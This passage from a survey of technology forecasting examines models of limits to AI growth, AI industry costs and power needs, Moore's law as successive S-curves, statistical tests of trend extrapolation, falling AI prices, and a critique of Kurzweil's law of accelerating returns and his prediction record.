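The one balancing loop represents diminishing returns. Bhardwaj and colleagues cite an estimate that raising a computing budget from $10 million to $100 million increased the share of working AI-written programs from about 65% to 75%, and that a trillion-dollar model would reach only 91%. By this estimate, each tenfold increase in spending removes roughly a quarter of the remaining failures. The estimate covers only the effect of spending, but methods have also improved. By late 2026, AI models often completed software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and none had cost close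 to a trillion dollars.

The ecological and social chains do not lead back to growth because, according to the paper, nobody yet holds the companies accountable for the damage. Protests against data centres could eventually close the social loop. The diagram also omits loops in which customer revenue pays for larger models or AI speeds up AI research, although either could matter more than hype.

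Bhardwaj and colleagues also diagrammed the industry's attempts to get around three limits. More efficient hardware saves energy, but the savings encourage companies to build larger models, a rebound effect. AI-generated synthetic data can make up for scarce human writing for a while, but it can also degrade later models trained on it. New power stations relieve a shortage of electricity but make companies more dependent on a growing supply, which draws attention away from smaller, more efficient models.

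All these loops are drawn only as arrows, which show the direction of an effect but not its size or delay. The diagrams therefore cannot show whether or when diminishing returns will outweigh investment. The paper warns of overshoot and collapse, but the same arrows are also compatible with an S-curve or decades of further growth.

### Two attempts to add numbers

Guliyeva and colleagues added one of these effects, pollution, to the 2004 version of World3. They assumed that AI receives a certain share of industrial output, and multiplied that spending by estimates of the carbon emissions and electronic waste it causes per unit. The result adds to the model's existing stock of long-lived pollution. Pollution peaks later and 4% higher than in the standard run, and is 45% higher in 2100.

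The rest of World3 then responds to the extra pollution, but the simulation is very partial because AI does not affect productivity, resource use or investment in it. The authors expected the added source to increase pollution, and it did. The 45% figure is also partly due to a low base, because pollution in the standard run has fallen far below its peak by 2100. The authors present the work as a proof of concept and say that their estimates could be wrong by a factor of ten.

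Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, calculate how long energy use can grow before it reaches a fixed limit. At a constant growth rate r, the time is k/r, where k is the natural logarithm of the limit divided by current use. Waste heat would raise the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water at roughly 22,000 times today's energy use, which makes k about 10. Energy use would reach that limit in 333 years at 3% annual growth and in 67 years at 15%, their rate for AI.

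However, this calculation applies AI's growth rate to all the energy the world uses. Data centres used only about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, and starting from their actual consumption adds about 40 years. Nachtrieb and Smith also expect AI to use as much electricity as everything else combined by about 2050. If other demand grows by 2% a year, as in their simulation, that happens around 2056. Their AI figures appear to cover all data centres, so even the starting point is uncertain.

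Their simulation calculates how fuel stocks shrink and how long new power plants take to build, but fixes demand growth in advance. A diagram shows the loop through which scarce energy would slow demand, and the discussion covers higher electricity prices, better efficiency and a shortage of training data, but the simulation includes none of these. It can therefore show that 15% growth cannot last for centuries, but not when it will end. Smith works for the rocket company Blue Origin, and the paper calls collecting solar power in space "the obvious next step" if growth continues.

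### Money, chips and power in 2026

More ordinary limits, such as a shortage of capital, could slow AI within years. Bhardwaj and colleagues reported that some of the largest technology companies needed about $600 billion in annual revenue to break even on their data-centre spending, and were about $500 billion short. They noted that OpenAI expected to lose $5 billion in 2024, but concluded that capital was not yet scarce.

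In 2026, OpenAI's revenue and losses were both growing. The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) put the company's third-quarter revenue at $10 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier, and its adjusted operating loss at $10.9 billion. Investors were still covering the losses, so the balancing loop that would begin if they refused had not yet stopped growth.

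Chip sales had not levelled off either. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, took in $115.8 billion in one quarter, twice as much as a year before, and about 93% of it came from data centres, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). However, a chip shortage could also increase revenue by raising prices.

Forecasters have worried about power for longer. *The "crisis of noosphere" as a limiting factor* (2014) already described the energy needs of data centres as an obstacle to the Singularity. In 2024 data centres still used only a small part of the world's electricity, but their consumption was growing by about 15% a year, and the recent jump in chip sales suggests that it has since grown faster. Bhardwaj and colleagues cite a projection that the largest training runs of 2030 would use 5,000 times as much computation as the run that produced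 Meta's Llama 3.1 model in 2024, with hardware and methods 24 times as power-efficient. The Llama run drew about 27 megawatts, so such a run would need more than 5 gigawatts, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors.

The world can generate that much power, but perhaps not where and when companies want it. Existing supplies are under contract, and new ones take years to build. This kind of delay produces overshoot, because companies must order power and buildings for the demand they expect several years ahead. If customers then pay less than expected, the industry will have too much capacity and investment will fall, as it did after the dot-com boom. Such a slump could come long before any physical limit, and growth could resume afterwards. None of the three AI models could be used to predict when a slump would come, because none includes revenue.

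## Moore's law as a chain of S-curves

In his critique of World3, Nordhaus argued that technology can keep raising a limit faster than growth approaches it. Computer chips are the best-documented example. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, has roughly held for half a century, even though successive manufacturing methods ran out of room for improvement. Many Singularity forecasts extend this trend, so their reliability depends on why it has lasted and how much longer it can continue.

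### What Moore predicted

Gordon Moore directed research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor and later co-founded Intel. The Computer History Museum's *1965* describes how he drew a line through five points for the years 1959 to 1964. Each point showed the number of components per chip that minimized the cost of each component. Chips with fewer components waste packaging, and chips with more are more likely to contain a defect. The lowest-cost number had been doubling every year, and Moore extended the line to 65,000 components in 1975.

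In 1975 Moore lengthened his predicted doubling time to two years, according to the Computer History Museum. *Progress in Digital Integrated Electronics* (Moore, 1975) traced past growth to larger chips, finer lines and more efficient layouts. Lines had narrowed from 25 micrometres in 1961 to 5, which alone let about 25 times as many components fit in the same area. But layouts had little wasted space left, so Moore expected growth to slow.

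Both rates were about right. Burg and Ausubel studied Fairchild and Intel chips from 1959 to 2013 in *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density* (2021), and found that transistor counts doubled every 14 months in an early phase and every 25 months later. Part of the growth came from larger chips, whose area doubled every 8.3 years. The number of transistors per square millimetre therefore doubled more slowly, every 17 months in the early phase and every 33 months later.

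### Transistors, speed, energy and cost

The chip encyclopedia WikiChip notes that people often misread Moore's law as a statement about performance or clock speed, the number of cycles a processor completes each second. Until the mid-2000s the mistake made little difference, because smaller transistors were also faster and used less energy. Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM had explained why in 1974, and engineers call the pattern Dennard scaling.

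If engineers shrink a transistor's dimensions and voltage by a factor of k, it switches k times as fast. The power it uses is proportional to CV²f, where C is its capacitance (the charge it stores per volt), V is the voltage and f is the clock speed. C falls by a factor of k and V² by k², while f rises by k, so power falls by k². Since k² times as many transistors fit into the same area, the chip runs faster without getting hotter. With k = 1.4, each generation doubled the number of transistors, raised the clock speed by 40% and cut the energy per switch by almost two-thirds.

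This stopped working when engineers could no longer lower the voltage much, because at low voltages transistors leak current even when switched off. At a fixed voltage, the same shrinkage with the same increase in clock speed would double the heat from each square millimetre. The clock speed of Intel's processors rose from 740 kilohertz in 1971 to 3.8 gigahertz in 2004. Its fastest desktop chip in 2024 reached 6.2 gigahertz, but would have passed 600 gigahertz at the earlier pace.

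Transistor counts kept rising, and manufacturers used the extra transistors to put several processors on one chip. Burg and Ausubel doubt that this can fully replace faster clocks, since only some tasks divide into parts that can run at the same time. Neural network training divides very well, so AI kept benefiting from the extra processors after ordinary programs had largely stopped getting faster.

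| Quantity | Recent growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per Nvidia AI chip, 2020–2024 | 54 billion to 208 billion | 2.1 years |
| Transistors per piece of silicon in those chips | 54 billion to 104 billion | 4.3 years |
| Clock speed of Intel's fastest desktop chip, 2004–2024 | 3.8 to 6.2 gigahertz | 28 years |
| Operations per unit of energy, leading AI chips | 40% a year | 2 years |
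| Operations per second, AI chips | 36% a year | 2.3 years |
| Performance per dollar, AI chips since 2023 | 49% a year | 1.7 years |

Rahman gives the energy figure in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* and the figure for operations per second in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*. Both figures predate Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which went on sale in 2024. The figure for performance per dollar is more recent and comes from *Trends in AI* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI.

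The first two rows differ because Nvidia's 2024 chip consists of two joined pieces of silicon. The two-year doubling has continued, but half of the growth since 2020 came from adding silicon.

### How S-curves add up to an exponential

Suppose three technologies do the same job, and each follows a logistic curve, X = M / (1 + e^(−a(t − t₀))), where M is the ceiling, a is the growth rate and t₀ is the inflection point. All three have a growth rate of 0.5 per year. Their ceilings are 10, 100 and 1,000, and their inflection points fall in years 0, 10 and 20.

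| Year | First | Second | Third | Total | Steady tenfold growth per decade | Total if the third is ten years late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 5.7 | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| 5 | 9.2 | 7.6 | 0.6 | 17 | 18 | 17 |
| 10 | 9.9 | 50 | 6.7 | 67 | 57 | 60 |
| 15 | 10 | 92 | 76 | 178 | 181 | 103 |
| 20 | 10 | 99 | 500 | 609 | 572 | 116 |
| 25 | 10 | 100 | 924 | 1,034 | 1,807 | 186 |
| 30 | 10 | 100 | 993 | 1,103 | 5,715 | 610 |

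The total stays within 17% of a pure exponential for twenty years while growing a hundredfold. It keeps growing after year 5, even though the leading technology has by then reached 92% of its ceiling, so a critic who took that figure as a sign that the total would level off would be wrong. The technology that dominates in year 20 supplies only 3% of the total in year 5. But exponential growth continues only if new technologies keep arriving, each with a ceiling ten times higher than the last. Without a fourth technology, the total flattens soon after year 20.

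Burg and Ausubel fitted a sum of this kind to transistor density and identified six waves, with inflection points in about 1966, 1972, 1980, 1991, 1999 and 2008. Each ceiling was between 8 and 22 times as high as the one before. In a typical wave, density rose at least tenfold in about six years and then barely changed for at least three. They link the waves to inventions such as the silicon-gate transistor around 1970 and, in the 1990s, the use of deep-ultraviolet lasers to print circuits.

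Burg and Ausubel compared models using a score that falls with a closer fit and rises with extra parameters, so lower is better. Two successive exponentials scored −26, two logistic waves −40 and six waves −46. The evidence for steps is reasonable, but the evidence for exactly six is weaker, because the six-wave model has 18 parameters for at most 55 yearly observations, and the same observations were used to locate the waves. Prices can also move in steps. According to Epoch AI, AI chip performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Blackwell.

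Nothing guarantees that a chain of S-curves will continue, because each new technology has to arrive in time. With the ten-year delay in the last column of the table, the total grows by 13% between years 15 and 20 instead of more than tripling. Chip makers had a similar but milder setback. They had hoped to start printing circuits with extreme ultraviolet light in the 2000s, but it reached mass production only around 2019. Meanwhile they printed the finest layers in several passes, which cost more, and Intel's 10-nanometre process came about three years late.

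Someone must also be willing to pay for the successor. Airlines flew Concorde at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, then went back to slower aircraft, largely because Concorde cost too much to run. In chips, each wave has needed more research than the last, but demand has so far grown enough to pay for it. AI now provides that demand, as Burg and Ausubel suggested it might.

### Predictions of the end

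In 1965 Moore saw no reason for the yearly doubling to change for at least ten years, and in 1975 he revised his forecast.

Physicists and engineers then underestimated how far transistors could shrink. In *Fundamental limitations in microelectronics* (1972), Bruce Hoeneisen and Carver Mead calculated that a transistor's channel, through which current flows, could be no shorter than about a quarter of a micrometre. Manufacturers passed that length in the late 1990s. Moore said in 2007 that chips would meet a fundamental limit in ten to fifteen years. Transistors were still shrinking after 2022, though more slowly.

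Robert Colwell, a former chief architect at Intel, said in 2013 that Moore's law could end as early as 2020, or perhaps in 2022. He was close if the law refers to the number of transistors on one piece of silicon, where the doubling time has stretched to about four years, but wrong, at least for Nvidia's AI chips, if it refers to the number in a finished chip. Theodore Modis also predicted a ceiling for transistor counts by fitting an S-curve to them.

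In a forecast they called speculative, Burg and Ausubel fitted a larger S-curve through the inflection points of the six waves. It levelled off after one or possibly two more waves. Their sixth wave had a ceiling of about 10 million transistors per square millimetre. Nvidia's H100 chip of 2022 has 98 million per square millimetre, so roughly one more tenfold wave has already arrived. The comparison is imprecise because AI chips tend to be denser than the Intel processors in Burg and Ausubel's data, but if the forecast is right, at most one wave is left.

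### Testing the law on 62 technologies

If chips were unique, we could learn little about other technologies from their record. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues collected 10 to 39 years of cost data for 62 products, from transistors to beer. They tested six formulas by hindcasting, which means fitting a formula to the data up to a past year, forecasting later costs and comparing the forecasts with the actual costs.

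One formula was a general version of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each year. Another was Wright's law, which the engineer Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936. In Wright's law, cost falls by a constant percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. A formula from Nordhaus that combined the two fitted past data well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it. Other models with many parameters, like the six waves, can also fit past data well and forecast badly.

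The two laws perform alike because production usually grows exponentially too. If cost falls as e^(−bt) and cumulative production grows as e^(gt), then cost is proportional to cumulative production raised to the power −b/g, which is Wright's law. With b = 0.1 and g = 0.3, each doubling of cumulative production cuts cost by 21%. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) later confirmed that Wright's law is only slightly better, and found that when one law's forecast is far off, the other's is usually off in the same direction.

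The difference could still be large for Singularity forecasts. Under Moore's law, progress depends on time, while under Wright's law it slows as soon as production stops growing exponentially. The data cannot show which law is right because production kept growing in almost all the cases.

### How far ahead a trend can be extended

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how wrong such forecasts should be. They treat progress as a random walk with drift:

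y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the natural logarithm of cost, μ is the average yearly change in y, and n is a random shock of typical size K. In a random walk, each year starts from the previous year's value, so shocks accumulate, whereas a bad year has no lasting effect on a fixed trend line.

To forecast h years ahead, Farmer and Lafond start from the latest cost and extend the average change over the last m years. The typical error in y is then

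K × √[ (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (h + h²/m) ]

The term h comes from future shocks, which more data cannot remove. The term h²/m comes from misjudging the trend, and it shrinks as the record gets longer. It exceeds h when the forecast covers a longer period than the record, as Moore's did in 1965.

For the cost of a transistor, μ is −0.50 and K is 0.24. The table shows the factor by which a typical forecast would miss.

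| Years ahead | 5-year record | 10-year record | 20-year record | 40-year record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 2.9 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 6.4 | 3.4 | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| 20 | 30 | 8.2 | 5.0 | 3.9 |

Farmer and Lafond checked the method with more than 6,000 hindcasts for 53 technologies. Errors grew with the horizon and shrank with longer records much as the formula predicts, but they were larger because years of fast or slow progress tend to cluster. Correcting for this raises the factor of 3.9 in the last row to about 6. Since transistor costs fell by 39% a year, a forecast that is wrong by a factor of 6 is still less than four years early or late.

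The method also gives a range for the cost of solar panels, which fell by about 10% a year to $0.82 per watt in 2013. For 2024 the central forecast was 27 cents, with a 95% range from 6 cents to $1.24. By then Chinese factories were selling panels for about 10 cents per watt (roughly 7 cents in 2013 money), just above the bottom of the range.

These results favour extending exponentials over guessing where they will bend, at least for a decade or so. But Farmer and Lafond left out 13 of their original 66 technologies, including nuclear power, which became more expensive, because the costs of these technologies had not clearly fallen. The test therefore shows only how well people can forecast technologies that turned out to improve, and nobody knows in advance which ones will. Progress was also somewhat slower than forecast at horizons beyond 11 years, as it would be if S-curves were bending,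 though Farmer and Lafond had less data for such long horizons.

### The price of a given AI score

AI has recently become cheaper much faster than chips have. In a report for Epoch AI, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five standard tests of mathematics, science and games. That cost fell by 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. For example, the cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents less than 18 months later.

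This is a different kind of trend from Moore's law, and better chips explain only a small part of it. They improve performance per dollar about 1.5-fold a year, so a factor of almost nine must come from elsewhere. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the causes in *The Price of Progress*, and found a slower fall of between 5- and 10-fold a year from April 2024 to November 2025. To exclude falling profit margins, they looked at models that anyone can download and run, where competition keeps prices near cost. After they also divided out the falling price of hardware, a fall of about 3-fold a year remained, which they credit to better algorithms. Prices can also fall because investors cover a company's losses, as OpenAI's investors were still doing in 2026.

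The price of reaching any given score also falls more slowly over time. According to Roodman and Bye, it drops at a rate of 75-fold a year when a model first reaches the score, but at only 4.7-fold a year two years later. The average rate stays high partly because new models keep reaching new scores, so the overall trend is another chain of flattening curves. The record is also very short, with about three years of detailed data from Roodman and Bye. With yearly data, Farmer and Lafond's formula gives a finite error only when the record covers more than three yearly changes.

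Other methods give much smaller declines. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) built a quality-adjusted price index from 3,208 models. The index fell by about half each year. Leaving out benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into the training data changed the yearly rate by 0.49 on a logarithmic scale, compared with a total decline of 0.73.

The price buyers pay per completed task stopped falling. Newer models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and Zhu found that the amount of this extra text grew faster than its price fell. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that running a frontier model on a benchmark became between 3 and 18 times more expensive each year. On the science test, about half of the improvement in scores was associated with higher spending per question.

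## Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and computer scientist, regards Moore's law as one case of a much broader pattern. He began collecting data on technology around 1980 to time his inventions, and came to believe that progress speeds up regularly enough to forecast decades ahead. He derives the best-known dates in Singularity forecasting from this "law of accelerating returns", 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the Singularity.

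### The argument

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argued that technological progress speeds itself up. People use their best tools to build better ones, as engineers use computers to design computers, so each advance arrives sooner than the last. He estimated that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade. At that pace, the twenty-first century would contain about 15,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. Kurzweil also expected the doubling to speed up, and put the figure at about 20,000 years.

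Kurzweil measures the rate of progress by how long a "paradigm shift", a change of basic approach, takes. In his account, a shift took a century or two around the year 1000 and a few years around 2000. That time halved roughly six times in a thousand years, but it would have halved a hundred times if the rate of progress had doubled every ten years. The ten-year figure can therefore describe only the recent past, and he has no independent measure of progress to check it against.

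As computers become more useful, companies also spend more on improving them, so the growth rate itself rises. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) contrasts the handful of computer projects of the 1940s with an industry that took in more than a trillion dollars a year.

Kurzweil accepts that any single method follows an S-curve, but he expects a chain of successors to keep overall progress exponential, as happened with computer chips. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (Kurzweil, 2010), he says a method near its limit creates "research pressure" to find the next one. This pressure explains why people look for a successor, but not why one should exist.

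Kurzweil accepts that growth in computing has physical limits. In 2001 he expected computing to approach them only after the 21st century, but in 2010 he calculated that it would reach them late in the century.

Kurzweil's best example is the human genome. According to his 2005 book, biochemists in 1990 had just spent a year reading one ten-thousandth of it, and many thought the whole genome would take a century or more. But if they read twice as much each year as the year before, they finish in the fourteenth year, and the project did finish in 2003.

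### The mathematics, and a test of it

The 2001 essay also contains a small model. Let V be the computing power that a fixed sum buys, W the accumulated knowledge of how to build computers, and N the total spending on computing. Kurzweil assumes that

V = c₁W
dW/dt = c₂NV

where c₁ and c₂ are constants. If N is constant, W grows exponentially. If N grows exponentially, so does the percentage growth rate of W, and the result is a double exponential. (The solution printed in the essay has t² in the exponent, which is a slower curve, but the equations do give a double exponential.)

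Kurzweil assumes in his model that a given amount of computing always adds the same amount of knowledge, however much people already know. If discoveries become harder to make, growth is slower and may not accelerate at all.

Kurzweil fitted a double exponential to 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century. Computing power for $1,000, in calculations per second, is

10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

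| Year | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | 1.2 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 billion | 1.2 years |
| 2026 | 1.1 × 10¹⁷ | 10.5 months |
| 2045 | 2.4 × 10²⁴ | 8.3 months |

Unlike an ordinary exponential, this law has a doubling time that shrinks, but the shrinking has not continued. Since 2023 the performance per dollar of AI chips has doubled about every 1.7 years, roughly half as fast as the formula requires. Kurzweil's own figure for the doubling time has also grown longer. His 2005 book compares the slow growth of mammals' brains with computers that double in capacity "every year". The same comparison in his 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, gives a doubling time of about 16 months, according to expanding.mind's outline of the book.

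The programmer Dan Luu argues in *futurist predictions* (2022) that the acceleration Kurzweil claimed was never well supported. Chip makers briefly beat their own schedule around 2000, but engineers widely expected this to be temporary and knew that smaller transistors would soon stop bringing the usual gains in speed. Luu thinks Kurzweil looked at the shape of the curve and ignored the mechanism. Theodore Modis has also criticised Kurzweil's curve fits.

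### How he gets 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil combined a hardware forecast with a software forecast to predict that computers would pass the Turing test by 2029, meaning that a judge could not tell a machine from a person in conversation. In 2005 he expected supercomputers to match the brain's computing power by 2010 and personal computers to do so by 2020. He also expected brain scans to show how each region works, giving programmers "effective software models of human intelligence" by the mid-2020s. He then allowed a few years to put the hardware and software together.

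According to a press account by Orf (2026), *Ljudi će dosegnuti singularnost u roku od 19 godina*, Kurzweil in 1999 tied human-level AI to machines that perform a trillion operations per second, which he expected in 2029. This cannot be right, because his 2001 essay estimated one brain at 20,000 times that speed and mentioned an IBM supercomputer, due by 2005, that would perform a thousand trillion operations per second.

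Kurzweil derived the 2045 date in his 2005 book. He calculated that by the mid-2040s, $1,000 would buy 10²⁶ calculations per second, his estimate for all human brains combined. A world spending a trillion dollars a year on computing would therefore buy a billion times that capacity each year. He set the Singularity at this point because he judged the change large enough to transform human life.

A double exponential is finite at every date, so nothing special happens to Kurzweil's curve in 2045. If Kurzweil had chosen a millionfold threshold instead of a billionfold one, his formula would have put the Singularity about seven years earlier. The date depends much more on the growth rate. In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil predicted that $1,000 would buy the computing power of one human brain in about 2023 and of the whole human race in about 2049. Those two levels are 33 doublings apart, which would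 take more than 55 years, rather than 26, at the recent rate of improvement in AI chips.

In *The Singularity Is Nearer*, Kurzweil still expects the Singularity around 2045, when tiny robots in the brain would connect it to remote computers. In September 2026 he was still predicting human-level AI around 2029 and the Singularity by 2045, according to itmania.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* (2026).

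However, Kurzweil now predicts a smaller change. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), an essay hosted by the University of Southern California, quotes his earlier statement that people would multiply their intelligence "a billion fold" by 2045. His recent figure is a millionfold. Neither number has a clear unit, so the reduction may mean little, but in exponential growth a factor of a thousand is ten doublings, or about 13 years at the rate he now uses.

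### The countdown chart

The best-known chart in the 2005 book, "Countdown to Singularity", extends the argument back to the origin of life. Each point is a milestone, such as the first cells, the first mammals, farming, printing or the personal computer. The horizontal axis shows how long ago the milestone happened and the vertical axis shows the time until the next one, both on logarithmic scales. The points fall close to a straight line, with the gaps shrinking from two billion years between life and complex cells to 14 years between the personal computer and the World Wide Web.

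Kurzweil presents the line as evidence of exponential growth, but exponential growth would not produce a straight line on these axes. A straight line at this angle means that the gap between each milestone and the next is a fixed share of the time left before the present. The number of milestones per year at date t is then proportional to 1/(T − t), where T is the date when the chart ends. This is hyperbolic growth with a finite-time singularity at T, the date from which Kurzweil measured backwards.

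Another objection is to the milestones themselves, since people remember recent events in more detail and older ones have left fewer traces. Suppose an author lists three events for every tenfold stretch of time: three from 10 to 100 years ago, three from 100 to 1,000, and so on. Each gap is then 54% of the time from the earlier event to the present, and the chart shows a straight line regardless of what happened. Covering the period from 10 years ago to 10 billion years ago takes nine such stretches, or 27 events.

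The choice of categories has a similar effect. Several of Kurzweil's milestones are successively narrower groups that include humans: mammals, primates, the family of apes and humans, the genus *Homo*, then *Homo sapiens*. A narrower group generally has a more recent origin. The same kind of list for a species of beetle would also seem to speed up as it approached that species.

Kurzweil answers that the line does not depend on his choice of events. He plotted fifteen lists from different sources, including *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. The points scattered more, but the trend remained. Modis, who had compiled two of the fifteen lists, grouped similar events from thirteen of them into 28 "canonical milestones", which also fell along a line.

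This is a good reply to the charge that Kurzweil picked convenient events, but a poor one to the objection about memory, because all the authors looked back from about the same date. Combining their lists cancels individual quirks but not a shared bias. Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that our memories are "dominated by our very recent experience", although he was explaining why other forecasters underestimate change.

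Lists of milestones compiled long ago would better test whether progress has accelerated or only seems to have because people remember recent events better. If it has accelerated, the last milestones in a list compiled in 1800 should be about a century apart. If memory explains the trend, they should be only a decade or so apart.

### Kelly's objection and Kurzweil's reply

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, made a related argument in 2006 in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, on his website The Technium. On an ordinary plot, an exponential always seems to turn a corner just before the end of the chart. Extending the chart by ten years flattens the old corner and produces a new one near the new end. The Singularity would therefore look close from any date, and Kelly compared it to a mirage that moves with the observer.

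Kelly also wrote that the countdown chart stopped about 30 years before the present, and that when the blogger Kevin Drum extended it, the line reached its end immediately. The personal computer and the Web were fourteen years apart. If each later gap is half as long as the one before, the remaining gaps add up to another fourteen years, and infinitely many milestones should have arrived by about 2005. Kelly added that Benjamin Franklin could have drawn the same chart in 1800 and concluded that the Singularity was happening then.

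In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* (2006), Kurzweil called Drum's extension "utterly invalid". He wrote that a line can't be extended when the time axis is logarithmic, and that the charts show only that there has been acceleration. He is right, but this means that the countdown chart, despite its name, can't support any date for the Singularity.

Kurzweil agreed that exponential growth is smooth and looks the same everywhere along the curve, but argued that its consequences depend on the level reached. When the early internet grew from 10,000 computers to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later it grew from 10 million to 80 million, which looks identical on a logarithmic plot but changed the world. He used "singularity" to mean a horizon that is hard to see beyond, not a point where something becomes infinite.

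This answers Kelly's argument if the forecaster can say which level matters and why. The forecaster cannot get that level from the curve alone, so Kurzweil's dates depend on his estimate of the brain's computing power. His 2005 book also says that technology was just reaching the "knee of the curve", but an exponential has no knee.

Kelly also doubted the feedback loop. He argued that a chimpanzee is far more intelligent than an ant but cannot build a mind smarter than its own, and that people may not be able to either. Kurzweil replied that chimpanzees lack the hands and brains for technology, whereas humans had already begun to model parts of their own brains.

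### Scoring the predictions

Kurzweil has published hundreds of dated predictions. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) contains long lists of them for 2009 and 2019. In 2010 he reviewed his predictions for 2009 and counted 115 of 147 as entirely correct, 12 as "essentially correct", 17 as partly correct and 3 as wrong.

In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong (2013) divided the same predictions into 172 statements and asked volunteers to judge them. A separate group on a volunteering website also judged them. In 2020, he repeated the exercise with 34 assessors and 105 statements about 2019.

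| Predictions | Assessor | True or mostly true | False or mostly false | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For 2009 | Kurzweil | 86% | 2%, plus 12% partly correct | – |
| For 2009 | Nine volunteers | 42% | 46% | 12% |
| For 2009 | Second group | 30% | 57% | 13% |
| For 2019 | 34 volunteers | 24% | 65% | 10% |

Armstrong recruited the first nine volunteers on the discussion site Less Wrong and a futurology forum, according to his companion post on the method. Eighteen people had offered to help. Each received the statements in a different random order, so that those who stopped early would not all judge the same ones.

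Much of the gap between Kurzweil and the volunteers comes from how they read the predictions. He predicted that computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry" by 2009, and counted this as true because people carried phones in their pockets and clipped music players to their clothes. He also counted some predictions as essentially correct if they were only a few years late, since he had made them for decades rather than single years. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* describes a similar difficulty with his 2005 forecast that computers would disappear by 2010. Computers were still on most desks, but small processors had also become part of ordinary objects.

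The volunteers' percentages are also imprecise. Some predictions were easy to get right. For example, Kurzweil predicted that in 2009 cars would use intelligent roads for long journeys but most local roads would still be conventional. The first part counted as a miss and the second as a hit. The 2019 prediction that assessors rated highest was that a human underclass would still be an issue. Other predictions, including several about virtual reality, tended to be right or wrong together. Luu scored a different list, taken from Wikipedia, and found only 7% correct, but he was the only assessor.

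A fair comparison would need other people's predictions from 1999, judged in the same way. Armstrong considered even a 30% score much better than chance, because many of the statements were quite specific. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) concluded that Kurzweil's predictions were surprisingly good but that his own assessment of them was very inaccurate. His score fell by almost half between his predictions for 2009 and those for 2019. If progress had accelerated as he expected, his longer-range forecasts should not have been so consistently early.

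### Better on software than on bodies and matter

The totals hide a large difference between fields.

| Field | Prediction | Due | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | A computer beats the world chess champion | 1998 | Happened in 1997 |
| Computing | Computers read documents and model their content | 2010s | Language models could do this by about 2020 |
| Computing | Phones translate speech | 2009 | First apps that year, good ones much later |
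| Computing | Carbon nanotubes are common in chips | 2019 | Chips still use silicon |
| Medicine | Remaining life expectancy grows by over a year per year | 2011 | Did not happen |
| Medicine | Drugs let people eat freely without gaining weight | 2010–2015 | Strong weight-loss drugs from 2021, which mainly reduce appetite |
| Nanotechnology | Machines make almost any product from cheap materials | 2020s | No such machine |
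| Daily life | Phone calls routinely include 3D images | 2019 | Did not happen |
| Daily life | Privacy remains a political issue despite strong encryption | 2019 | Happened |

A reader who commented on Armstrong's results in 2020 noticed the same pattern. Kurzweil had overestimated how much hardware and biology would change, but many of his software predictions had come true, often within the previous few years. Speech recognition and machine translation had improved suddenly, in a way that trends in the methods of 1999 would not have suggested.

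Kurzweil's forecasts for medicine show why the law transfers badly to other fields. In 2001 he wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year and would be rising by more than a year every year within ten years. Luu points out that the real annual increase was about 0.3 years worldwide and 0.2 in the United States. Much of the worldwide gain came from preventing early deaths in poorer countries, which does little to extend the longest lives.

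By 2016 Kurzweil had moved his forecast for this point, which he calls longevity escape velocity, to 2029. Gefen (2026), in *'By 2032, we will defeat aging'*, reports that Kurzweil now expects it around 2032. Luu complained that the forecast was slipping by more than a year per year, which was true from 2001 to 2016. In the ten years since, the forecast has slipped by only three. But most of the research Gefen describes is still in cell studies, animal tests or early human trials.

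Kurzweil argues that AI will now speed up medicine by testing millions of possible treatments on computers. This may well shorten the search for a drug, but researchers would still have to test the drug in people, and a trial of whether a treatment slows ageing has to last long enough for the participants to age.

Kurzweil has also changed what the law covers. In 2001 he applied it to "all of technology", but in 2010 he restricted it to information technologies. The narrower law fits the evidence better. However, he says that a field becomes subject to the law once it becomes an information technology, and that medicine recently did. Unless he specifies in advance how to recognise an information technology, he can explain any field's failure to follow the law by saying that it had not yet become one.

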